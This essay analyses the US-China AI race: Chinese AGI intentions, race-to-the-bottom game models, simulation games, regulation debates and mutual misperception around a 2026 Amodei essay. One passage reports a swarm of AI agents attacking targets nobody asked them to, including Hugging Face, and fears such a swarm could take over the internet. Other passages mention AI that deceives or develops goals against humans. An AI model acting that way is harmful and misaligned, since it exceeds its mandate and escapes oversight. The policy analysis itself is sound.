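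A good deal of evidence suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. The government's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, concerns the use of AI across industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Chinese spending is also small by American standards. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

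Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for a Manhattan Project in a 2024 report that relied on what Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called "threadbare evidence". *Two Loops* (2026), a more careful staff research paper from the same commission, distinguishes AGI from the Chinese idea of "general AI", which is about broad usefulness, higher factory productivity and models for particular industries.

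Matthew Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. China's 2017 national plan already listed general AI among its research aims. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore new frontiers in the field. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of humans. The city introduced measures in 2023 to pool computing power and fund research on large models, and Shanghai launched a programme for general AI in April 2025. Johnson argues that Chinese leaders want both the most advanced models and their widespread use, and see no need to choose between them.

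Some company heads talk about AGI much more bluntly than the government does. Wu Yongming of Alibaba said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, and Tang's plans for self-improving systems at Z.ai suggest a similar aim.

Johnson is right that Beijing isn't indifferent to AGI, but he overstates its place in policy. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used". He also finds that the AI+ Initiative in effect made applied AGI a national benchmark, although it doesn't mention AGI either. Part of the problem is that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI in the American sense, but Johanna Costigan, a co-editor of the DigiChina forum, translates it as "general-purpose" AI. Some of Johnson's examples,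 such as an Inner Mongolian competition for AI applications, fit her translation better than his.

The other side's argument is also weak in one respect, because the lack of any visible move to centralise computing power does not rule out a secret project. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk notes that China kept its nuclear weapons programme highly classified in its early years, and that nobody outside the country has a confident estimate of how much AI computing power it has. But a secret laboratory would need some of China's few star researchers, who form a close circle, so their absence would be noticed.

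Public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is speeding up the use of AI in the economy and the replacement of American chips. It supports research on general AI as one of several options, while a few Chinese companies seriously pursue general AI with much less money than their American competitors. This may change as the technology improves, because an official who mainly wants better factories can still end up paying for very capable models.

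Whether Ó hÉigeartaigh or Johnson is right, American talk of a lasting lead did not create a Chinese drive for superintelligence. On Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, China has not yet begun the race that Americans fear, so the prophecy has not fulfilled itself. On Johnson's account, China has been interested in general AI since 2017 and had an institute for it by 2020, well before the chip controls or Aschenbrenner's essay.

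### The case that China would compete anyway

China has ample reasons of its own to develop AI. It wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries, according to RAND, and its leaders also expect military benefits. American Affairs calls Beijing's desire for international leadership in AI "beyond dispute", even though China measures success differently from the United States. The Party would also want AI to improve censorship and surveillance even if it faced no foreign threat.

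Much of the pressure to develop AI faster comes from inside China. Graylin describes fierce competition for users among Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, and he thinks neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before it became famous in January 2025. RAND also attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies. Moonshot would have to improve its models to survive even if American politicians were friendly to China.

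China has also spent heavily on solar power, although American leaders were not threatening to use that technology to dominate the world. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in the DigiChina forum that China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in the latest year, compared with 55 in 2021, and that its factories can make about 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. The Chinese state can evidently build up a technology very quickly without being provoked. Anyone who attributes its AI programme mainly to fear of America needs to explain why that programme so closely resembles China's other industrial programmes.

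American progress can also speed up Chinese AI development without making Chinese leaders more afraid. According to a critique of the race in Lawfare, competitors quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up. The Korea Times reports that on September 8, 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models. If they are right, faster American progress gives China better models to learn from.

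This argument is strong and probably right for AI as a whole, but it is weakest on chips. The Chinese state wanted a chip industry before the controls, just as it wanted a solar industry, but China's AI companies kept buying from Nvidia until Washington stopped them from buying the best chips. China would have competed anyway, but it probably would have used more American hardware and been in less of a hurry to replace it.

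*Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes a common argument among supporters of an American race, that China would race whatever the United States did, so America may as well race too and skip the diplomacy. This follows only if China would race toward the same goal, and just as hard, whatever Washington did. The evidence on superintelligence casts doubt on whether China shares that goal, and its response to the chip controls suggests that American actions affect how hard it races.

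## How rivalry turns into less safety

Rivalry lowers safety if developers skip precautions to save time, or if governments stop requiring them. Speeding up is not dangerous in itself, since a country that builds more data centres and hires more engineers may get better models sooner and test them just as carefully. Much of the case that rivalry will lower safety comes from simple mathematical models, because nobody has yet completed a race to superintelligence. The actions of governments and companies in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence about how they behave when they believe they are in such a race.

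### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how rivalry reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

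Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The more a government fears lock-in under its rival, the closer its enmity is to 1.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. But such attitudes are conceivable. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

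Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The leader's safety then depends on what the second team would do:

1. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *D*.
2. If it does so, it wins, and its expected value is about *s* − *D*.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*.
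4. It therefore stays behind only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, explaining in one sentence that at this level the second team's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

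For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.4) × 0.5, also 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake it.

### A longer lead against a more frightened rival

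Consider a policy that lengthens the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.3. Its effect on safety depends on what it does to enmity.

| | Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Longer lead, doubled enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner argue that a large lead leaves room for caution, and the second row supports them. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of it to spend more time making superintelligence safe. Critics of the race fear that publicly pursuing a lasting lead makes the rival more desperate, as in the third row. Both sides can accept the same formula. In this example the lead grows by half, so the policy makes the world safer if enmity grows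 by less than half, which keeps it below 0.6, and more dangerous if enmity grows by more.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the enmity of the team in second place. If the United States is ahead, its safety level depends on how much China fears an American victory, not on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. This is mildly encouraging, because few Chinese writers seem to expect permanent American rule, so China's enmity may be lower than Americans assume. But the United States has to guess China's enmity. If it is 0.4 and Americans believe it is 0.8, the United States, with an advantage of 0.3, will choose a safety level of 0.375 when it could have chosen 0.75.

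Export controls probably do the most to lengthen Washington's lead, but they are also the American policy that Chinese officials complain about most. Dropping the talk of dominance might therefore not be enough to reach the second row of the table, where Washington lengthens its lead without frightening China.

The leader in the model also uses its whole lead for safety, because it has no other use for it. A real leader might prefer to get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would regard a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. Anthropic cares a great deal about safety, but in its good scenario for 2028, America's lead keeps growing. A laboratory that spends six months of its lead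 on testing gives up those six months. A big enough advantage in chips might allow America to spend part of its lead on safety and still pull ahead, but Anthropic cannot assume that it would do both.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and every team knows them all. Take two bitter rivals, with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities may lie anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows any capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. Teams that know they are almost equally capable have the strongest reason to reduce safety, whereas a team that knows neither capability has little reason to think a small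 reduction would win the race.

Lower enmity makes this effect much weaker. If enmity between the two rivals is 0.5, the chance of disaster when everyone knows everything falls from 42 to 23 percent. When enmity is low and capability matters little, sharing information can even be safer than each team knowing only its own position.

The number of teams also affects safety. In the model, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, two teams that know nothing about each other choose a safety level of 0.5, while five choose 0.2. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If teams disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

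The American and Chinese companies that publish their models' test scores have already given up most of the protection that comes from rivals not knowing each other's capabilities. Officials make the race feel even closer when they announce that the two countries are neck and neck. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

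### Later models

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries would slow down together. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

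A country whose rival is going slowly can gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, but it loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off going slowly together. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to go slowly as long as it expects the other to.

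Fear of lock-in can turn the second situation into the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that *A* is 100, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 15. If coming second is tolerable, with a value of 60, a country gains only 10 by accelerating, which is less than *c*, so two countries that trust each other can hold back. If people become convinced that coming second means subordination, and its value falls to 20, the gain rises to 20, which is more than *c*, and both accelerate even though the danger of the technology hasn't changed.

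Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is of this gentler kind, which they call a trust dilemma. In such a dilemma, restraint depends on the trust threshold described earlier. In the RAND model, a government should accelerate if it expects its rival to, because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both. Abraham and colleagues admit that two reckless countries may well be more dangerous than one. If so, a country might hold back even if it expects its rival to accelerate.

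They also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn ordinary returns on their AI in the meantime. Let *C* be a country's return per round when both go slowly, and *F* its return if it accelerates alone. When neither country changes its strategy, mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

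In the example with lock-in, the second bracket is 20 − 15, or 5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the slow path has to yield about 0.56 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield 5 more, nine times as much. Persuading two governments that AGI is imminent therefore makes restraint harder, even if the forecast is honest and correct.

Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to share enough information to check that each is keeping its promises. The earlier finding that ignorance is safer concerned a different kind of information, about capability. A team that knows its rival is level in capability is tempted to cut corners, but it has less need to if it knows the rival is still going slowly. In practice, inspectors who learned one of these things would probably learn the other. Abraham and colleagues also mention studies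 by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Robert Trager and others of how changing the price of computing power, or what rivals know, can promote cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes another RAND model, which adds dangers that accumulate as countries approach AGI, including misuse and proliferation. It finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

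These results all depend on simplifications. Armstrong and colleagues allow only one winner. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is certain to arrive, that both governments have the same view of its risks and benefits, and that companies follow their government's strategy. The last assumption is especially doubtful for the United States. Nobody has measured enmity or the value of coming second, so the results can indicate the direction of a change's effect but not its size.

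The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Abraham and colleagues also assume that haste is risky, so they can't be evidence for it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes part of this assumption, arguing that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows. If careful testing takes little time, or customers prefer a model they can trust, even a bitter rivalry might not reduce safety much. Abraham and colleagues also raise the possibility that a reckless country could have small accidents, face a public backlash and lose its lead.

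### Simulation games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as at least four governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, and try to build radically transformative AI. The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An expert in drawing out people's judgements questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

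The facilitators say that the technology companies generally ended up in a race. Players running companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Companies usually joined a bloc with their own government, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of models or secret algorithms was among the most common events. Players who agreed to slow down found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

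Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Over the four years, the facilitators came to think that success depended on an agreement assuring the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, as long as such an agreement protected Western states.

These findings resemble the models' predictions, but role-play is weak evidence for them. Players lose nothing if their country loses. The designers wanted to teach people about catastrophic risks and built the game around conditions resembling a race, so races were likely to occur. The findings are also the recollections of people who had spent years running the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the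 other, so the people who played China probably offered little insight into the Politburo.

The most useful result is probably the one about companies that promised governments safety but neglected it in private, because someone could look for the same behavior in real life.

### American rules and the Chinese threat

American officials and companies have repeatedly cited China as a reason not to regulate AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and in the same speech warned about authoritarian regimes using AI for military and surveillance purposes. In March, OpenAI warned the government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned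 that without the ban America would lose the AI race to China. Abiri, who collected these examples, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk.

The Action Plan of July 2025 then promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In September 2026, when the heads of some American laboratories spoke in favour of slowing down, opponents again cited China as a reason not to.

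Abiri teaches law at Peking University and is arguing a case, so he chose striking examples. They show that people use the Chinese threat as an argument, but not that doing so changes the law. Congress, for example, did not enact the ten-year ban. Companies also dislike costly rules whether or not they have a foreign competitor, and Abiri himself thinks the argument persists partly because it suits them. He cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the European Union if regulations there proved too strict.

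Still, an argument that so many people use probably has some effect. A legislator who would overrule a company that complains about its profits may hesitate when the company says that China will win.

Abiri's best objection to the Regulation Sacrifice is that it gains a country so little. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In the race model, a country that gives up safety for speed and then loses its lead has lowered *s* without any lasting increase in *D*.

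Some setbacks to American AI safety had causes other than rivalry with China. Early in 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency tried to dismiss all federal employees in their probationary period. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. A government thinking carefully about a race with China would have been unlikely to start by firing its AI experts.

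### Chinese rules and testing

China has had binding rules on AI for years. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) explains that they require companies to censor chatbots so that their answers follow the Party's positions and don't disturb social stability. These rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its AI companies even while it is trying to catch up. But a chatbot that never criticises the Party may still help someone write malware, so compliance with these rules is a poor measure of safety from the dangers that worry Anthropic or Armstrong.

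The cyberspace regulator is paying more attention to other dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of 2025 already described an AI that might compete with humanity for control. The version published in September 2026 adds that AI is increasingly able to act on people's behalf, affect the physical world and deceive. This is close to how many Western researchers describe the problem. But a framework that describes risks does not by itself make a company delay a model.

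Chinese laboratories seem less inclined to look for these dangers. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told reporters that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society as Americans do. Engineers in China say the technology is still too immature to threaten anyone's existence. According to Mint, neither the developers of China's leading models nor their regulators intend to slow down while America improves its own models.

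Rivalry explains part of this. A country in second place gives up its chance of first place if it pauses alone. But the engineers also say they don't think their models are dangerous yet, and a Chinese laboratory that believed this would test lightly even without an American rival. If disbelief is the main reason, we should expect Chinese companies to become more careful as their models improve. If rivalry is the main reason, we should expect them to become more careful only when they no longer fear being overtaken or never catching up.

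Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is an example of an official who takes AI safety seriously but still treats it as part of the contest. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) points out that his September list of risks did not mention Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slower pace, made at almost the same time. An official who thinks the danger comes from foreign AI will want China to have more AI of its own.

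### The warning in Qiushi

In mid-November 2026, a few days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is looser, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of intelligence.

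Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Six months earlier, the same journal published Yu Xiaohui's article, which treated AI's movement towards self-evolution mainly as part of a competition China had to win.

There is no sign so far that the warning has changed policy. The *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a decision by the leadership. The warning may also have had a diplomatic purpose, since the Chinese government was about to discuss AI with the American president and had good reason to appear responsible. After the meeting Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short official record adds little detail.

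Meanwhile, Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would explain why they pursue the technology described in *Qiushi* with little sign of alarm.

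The post appeared within a week of the *Qiushi* article, far too soon to judge the article's effect. New testing requirements for models that help to train their successors would be good evidence that the leadership was serious. If it was, the change could matter a great deal, because in the RAND model governments can escape the prisoner's dilemma once both believe that the downsides of acceleration outweigh the advantage of coming first. Officials throughout China and foreign governments can read the *Qiushi* article as a sign that Beijing may be moving towards that belief.

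### States or companies

A company can cut corners on safety because it fears China or because it fears a domestic competitor. One way to tell which fear caused a lapse is to ask whether it would have happened if only one country were developing AI.

Hasty releases would mostly have happened without the rivalry between the United States and China. An American laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American laboratory. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 New York Times article about Microsoft and Google, both American companies, choosing speed over caution. They also mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI. Newer American models also pushed the Chinese model Kimi K3 down the rankings soon after its release.

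In the race model, the nearest competitor can limit the leader's safety more than the most feared one does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that later work could give different rivals different levels of enmity. The leader would then have to keep every rival from overtaking it, so its safety could be no higher than the lowest value of *D*/*e* among them. As an invented example, suppose that China trails by 0.3 and has an enmity of 0.8, which limits the leader's safety to 0.375. An American competitor has an enmity of only 0.2, since it would lose money but not its independence if it lost the race. But it trails by just 0.05, which limits the leader's safety to 0.25. In this case, neither a longer lead over China nor less enmity from China would make the leader safer.

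Competition between American companies is a problem for both sides of the argument about a democratic lead. Anthropic cannot count on using a 12-month lead over China for extra testing if OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic. Critics who blame corner-cutting on fear of China may find that companies still cut corners after the fear has gone.

Rivalry between states explains lapses that no company could commit alone, such as a failure by Congress to pass safety rules, better than competition among companies does. A rule that slows every American laboratory equally doesn't change their ranking, so competition among them is a weak reason to oppose it. The rule can make America fall behind only if some competitor is beyond its reach, and China is by far the most important one. Companies would still resist the rule for the sake of profit and convenience, but the belief that the whole country might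 lose gives Congress a reason to listen to them.

States are also mainly responsible for failures to cooperate across borders. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on AI safety research, and would encourage secrecy that keeps the public from debating the risks. Military decisions are the clearest case of a danger that commercial competition could not explain. A weaker nuclear power that feared losing ground might hand some launch decisions to AI, as the Soviet Union partly automated its retaliation with its "dead hand" system. This remains a fear about the future, and several nations have given assurances against it.

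The two rivalries can also combine. A company in a close race can slow down without being overtaken only if its competitors must follow the same rule, and only governments can impose such a rule on all of them. If fear of China makes Washington unwilling to do so, rivalry between states removes the main check on rivalry between companies. An engineer may skip a test just to beat another Californian laboratory, but the rule that would have required the test may be missing because Congress was worried about China.

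## How China's answers confirm American fears

When China answers an American move, Americans have to judge what the answer shows about China's intentions. Chinese engineers, for example, are trying to build the chipmaking machines that Washington won't let them buy. An American who considers the chip controls an ordinary precaution may see no innocent reason for this effort and conclude that China wanted to dominate all along. Someone who thinks the controls would have alarmed any government will see the effort as much weaker evidence of that ambition.

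Jervis explained in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* why people are drawn to the first conclusion. Leaders know that they mean no harm and assume that their rivals know it too. When a rival arms anyway, they don't consider that it might be afraid, so they conclude that it must be aggressive. Jervis also argued that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe, and that they usually think a rival's behaviour is more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is.

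### How Washington read the 2017 plan

China's AI plan of July 2017 seems to have borrowed heavily from two White House reports published in 2016. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that plan, according to Transformer. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon's budget request for AI then rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

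This is the most complete example of the loop. Americans published plans, China imitated them, and Americans took the imitation as a challenge and spent more. But the Chinese plan did aim at world leadership and include military uses, so Americans could worry about it without misreading it. The Pentagon would probably have spent more on AI in those years anyway.

### Dulles and the Soviet Union

The best-known study of a statesman who could not be reassured is the political scientist Ole Holsti's 1962 analysis of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti scored what Dulles said about Soviet hostility, strength, success and general character in more than 400 speeches, press conferences and other public statements. When Dulles saw less hostility in Soviet policy, he attributed it to Soviet weakness or failure, and his opinion of the Soviet Union's character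 hardly changed.

In 1956, for instance, the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles thought that the Soviets needed the labour, and suggested that the men might make deadlier weapons instead. Holsti called this way of thinking the "inherent bad faith" model. People who think this way take a hostile act as showing the rival's true nature, and a friendly one as a sign of weakness or deceit.

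Dulles had reasons to be suspicious. A smaller army with more nuclear weapons can be more dangerous, and that autumn Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary. Holsti also had only Dulles's public statements to work from, and these were partly meant to persuade Congress and the allies. But Dulles's reasoning was still flawed, because it would have led him to the same conclusion whether or not he was right.

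An invented example shows what this does over time. Two American officials both think it 80 percent likely that China is aggressive. Both expect an aggressive China to answer American moves angrily 70 percent of the time, and a China that only wants safety to do so 30 percent of the time. After one angry reply, the probability that China is aggressive should rise to

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90.

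Two hypothetical American officials each start out 80 percent sure that China is hostile. One friendly reply from China should lower that to 63 percent. The first official adjusts this way, so three angry replies and three friendly ones leave her at 80 percent. The second counts the angry replies but dismisses the friendly ones as weakness or deceit, so the same six replies leave him 98 percent sure.

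He is also being inconsistent. If an aggressive China would send friendly replies just as often as a peaceful one, it would send angry replies just as often too, and he could learn nothing from either. The first official may be mistaken too. If the American move was threatening enough to anger any government, a peaceful China would be angry much more than 30 percent of the time, so an angry reply would be poor evidence of aggression.

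Some Americans treat Chinese calls for cooperation on AI much as Dulles treated the Soviet troop cut. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reports that Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. By this reasoning, Chinese scientists are helping China to win whether they recommend caution or build better models.

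### Amodei's essay of September 2026

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

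He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

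According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks the democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of the American lead. If they slowed more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. He believes these projects would run the risks American companies are trying to prevent or, if they escaped those risks, could put China in a position to dominate the democracies militarily.

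He also wants a longer American lead. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants better protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. In the race model of the previous section, a longer lead makes the leader safer only if it doesn't increase the rival's hostility too much. China's reactions over the following days give some idea of whether that condition would hold.

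### Three days of replies

Two Chinese statements from that week were not replies to Amodei, although they look like replies. On September 9 the commerce ministry was responding to the accusation of distillation that three American agencies had made the day before. According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, it rejected the accusation and threatened to retaliate if Washington used it to pressure Chinese companies, but also offered constructive talks on AI between the two governments. Chen Yixin's article on the six risks of AI came out in a magazine on September 13, one day after Amodei's essay, so Chen must have written it before the essay appeared.

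The first real replies came that Sunday in the Global Times. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. The paper's editorial went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). It also claimed that Amodei's true aim was to curb Chinese AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (The Standard, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

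On the same day, in Ireland, reporters asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety and that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

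On September 14, a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the essay's warning that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it.

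Guo was more conciliatory on Tuesday. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called on governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He wanted the United Nations to play the main role.

These dates don't fit well with a simple version of the loop. By Sunday, a day before Guo gave China's first official reply, Trump and Johnson had both prioritized staying ahead of China over slowing down. The Chinese replies made the two men's position easier to defend but did not cause it.

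Trump also said the campaign to slow AI delighted China, at a time when Chinese state media, including the Global Times, were attacking the best-known proposal as a plot against China. At least one side misunderstood whom a slowdown would help, and both reached conclusions that fit their existing suspicions.

### Containment behind both slowing down and pressing on

The most extreme version of this suspicion appears in a Global Times article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted on September 24 as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). In it, Chinese experts claim that the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both want to contain China and preserve American hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, thinks the companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, calls the talk of runaway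 AI a packaged story that protects the interests of capital.

This is bad-faith reasoning of the kind Holsti described. The experts see a bid for hegemony whether America speeds up or offers to slow down. They are right that both American camps, including Amodei, Trump and Johnson, want to stay ahead of China. But people can want that and also sincerely fear losing control of AI. Because the experts treat this fear as a disguise for wanting to stay ahead, Americans have no way to show them that it is real.

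Xin Qiang of Fudan University made a more careful objection in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), another Global Times report. He accepted that the two countries need common rules, but said AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. A rule that freezes everyone's rate of progress also keeps the ranking as it is, which benefits whoever is ahead. Xin's worry is closer to a fear of permanent dominance than most of what Chinese scholars have written, though he was talking about a technological lead, not irreversible rule.

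### Accurate and inaccurate quotation

The Chinese press accurately reported the most damaging part of the essay. Global Times quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, the period when he said AI would matter most to geopolitics. Xiang's summary, that Amodei wants both cooperation and restrictions, is also fair. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The two aims can go together, as they did when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over arms they were still building. But China has less reason to restrain its own AI development if America is openly trying to slow it.

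Other retellings changed the meaning:

| Original | Retelling | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei calls China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities" | Global Times has him describing China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities" | China goes from first among autocracies to first in the world |
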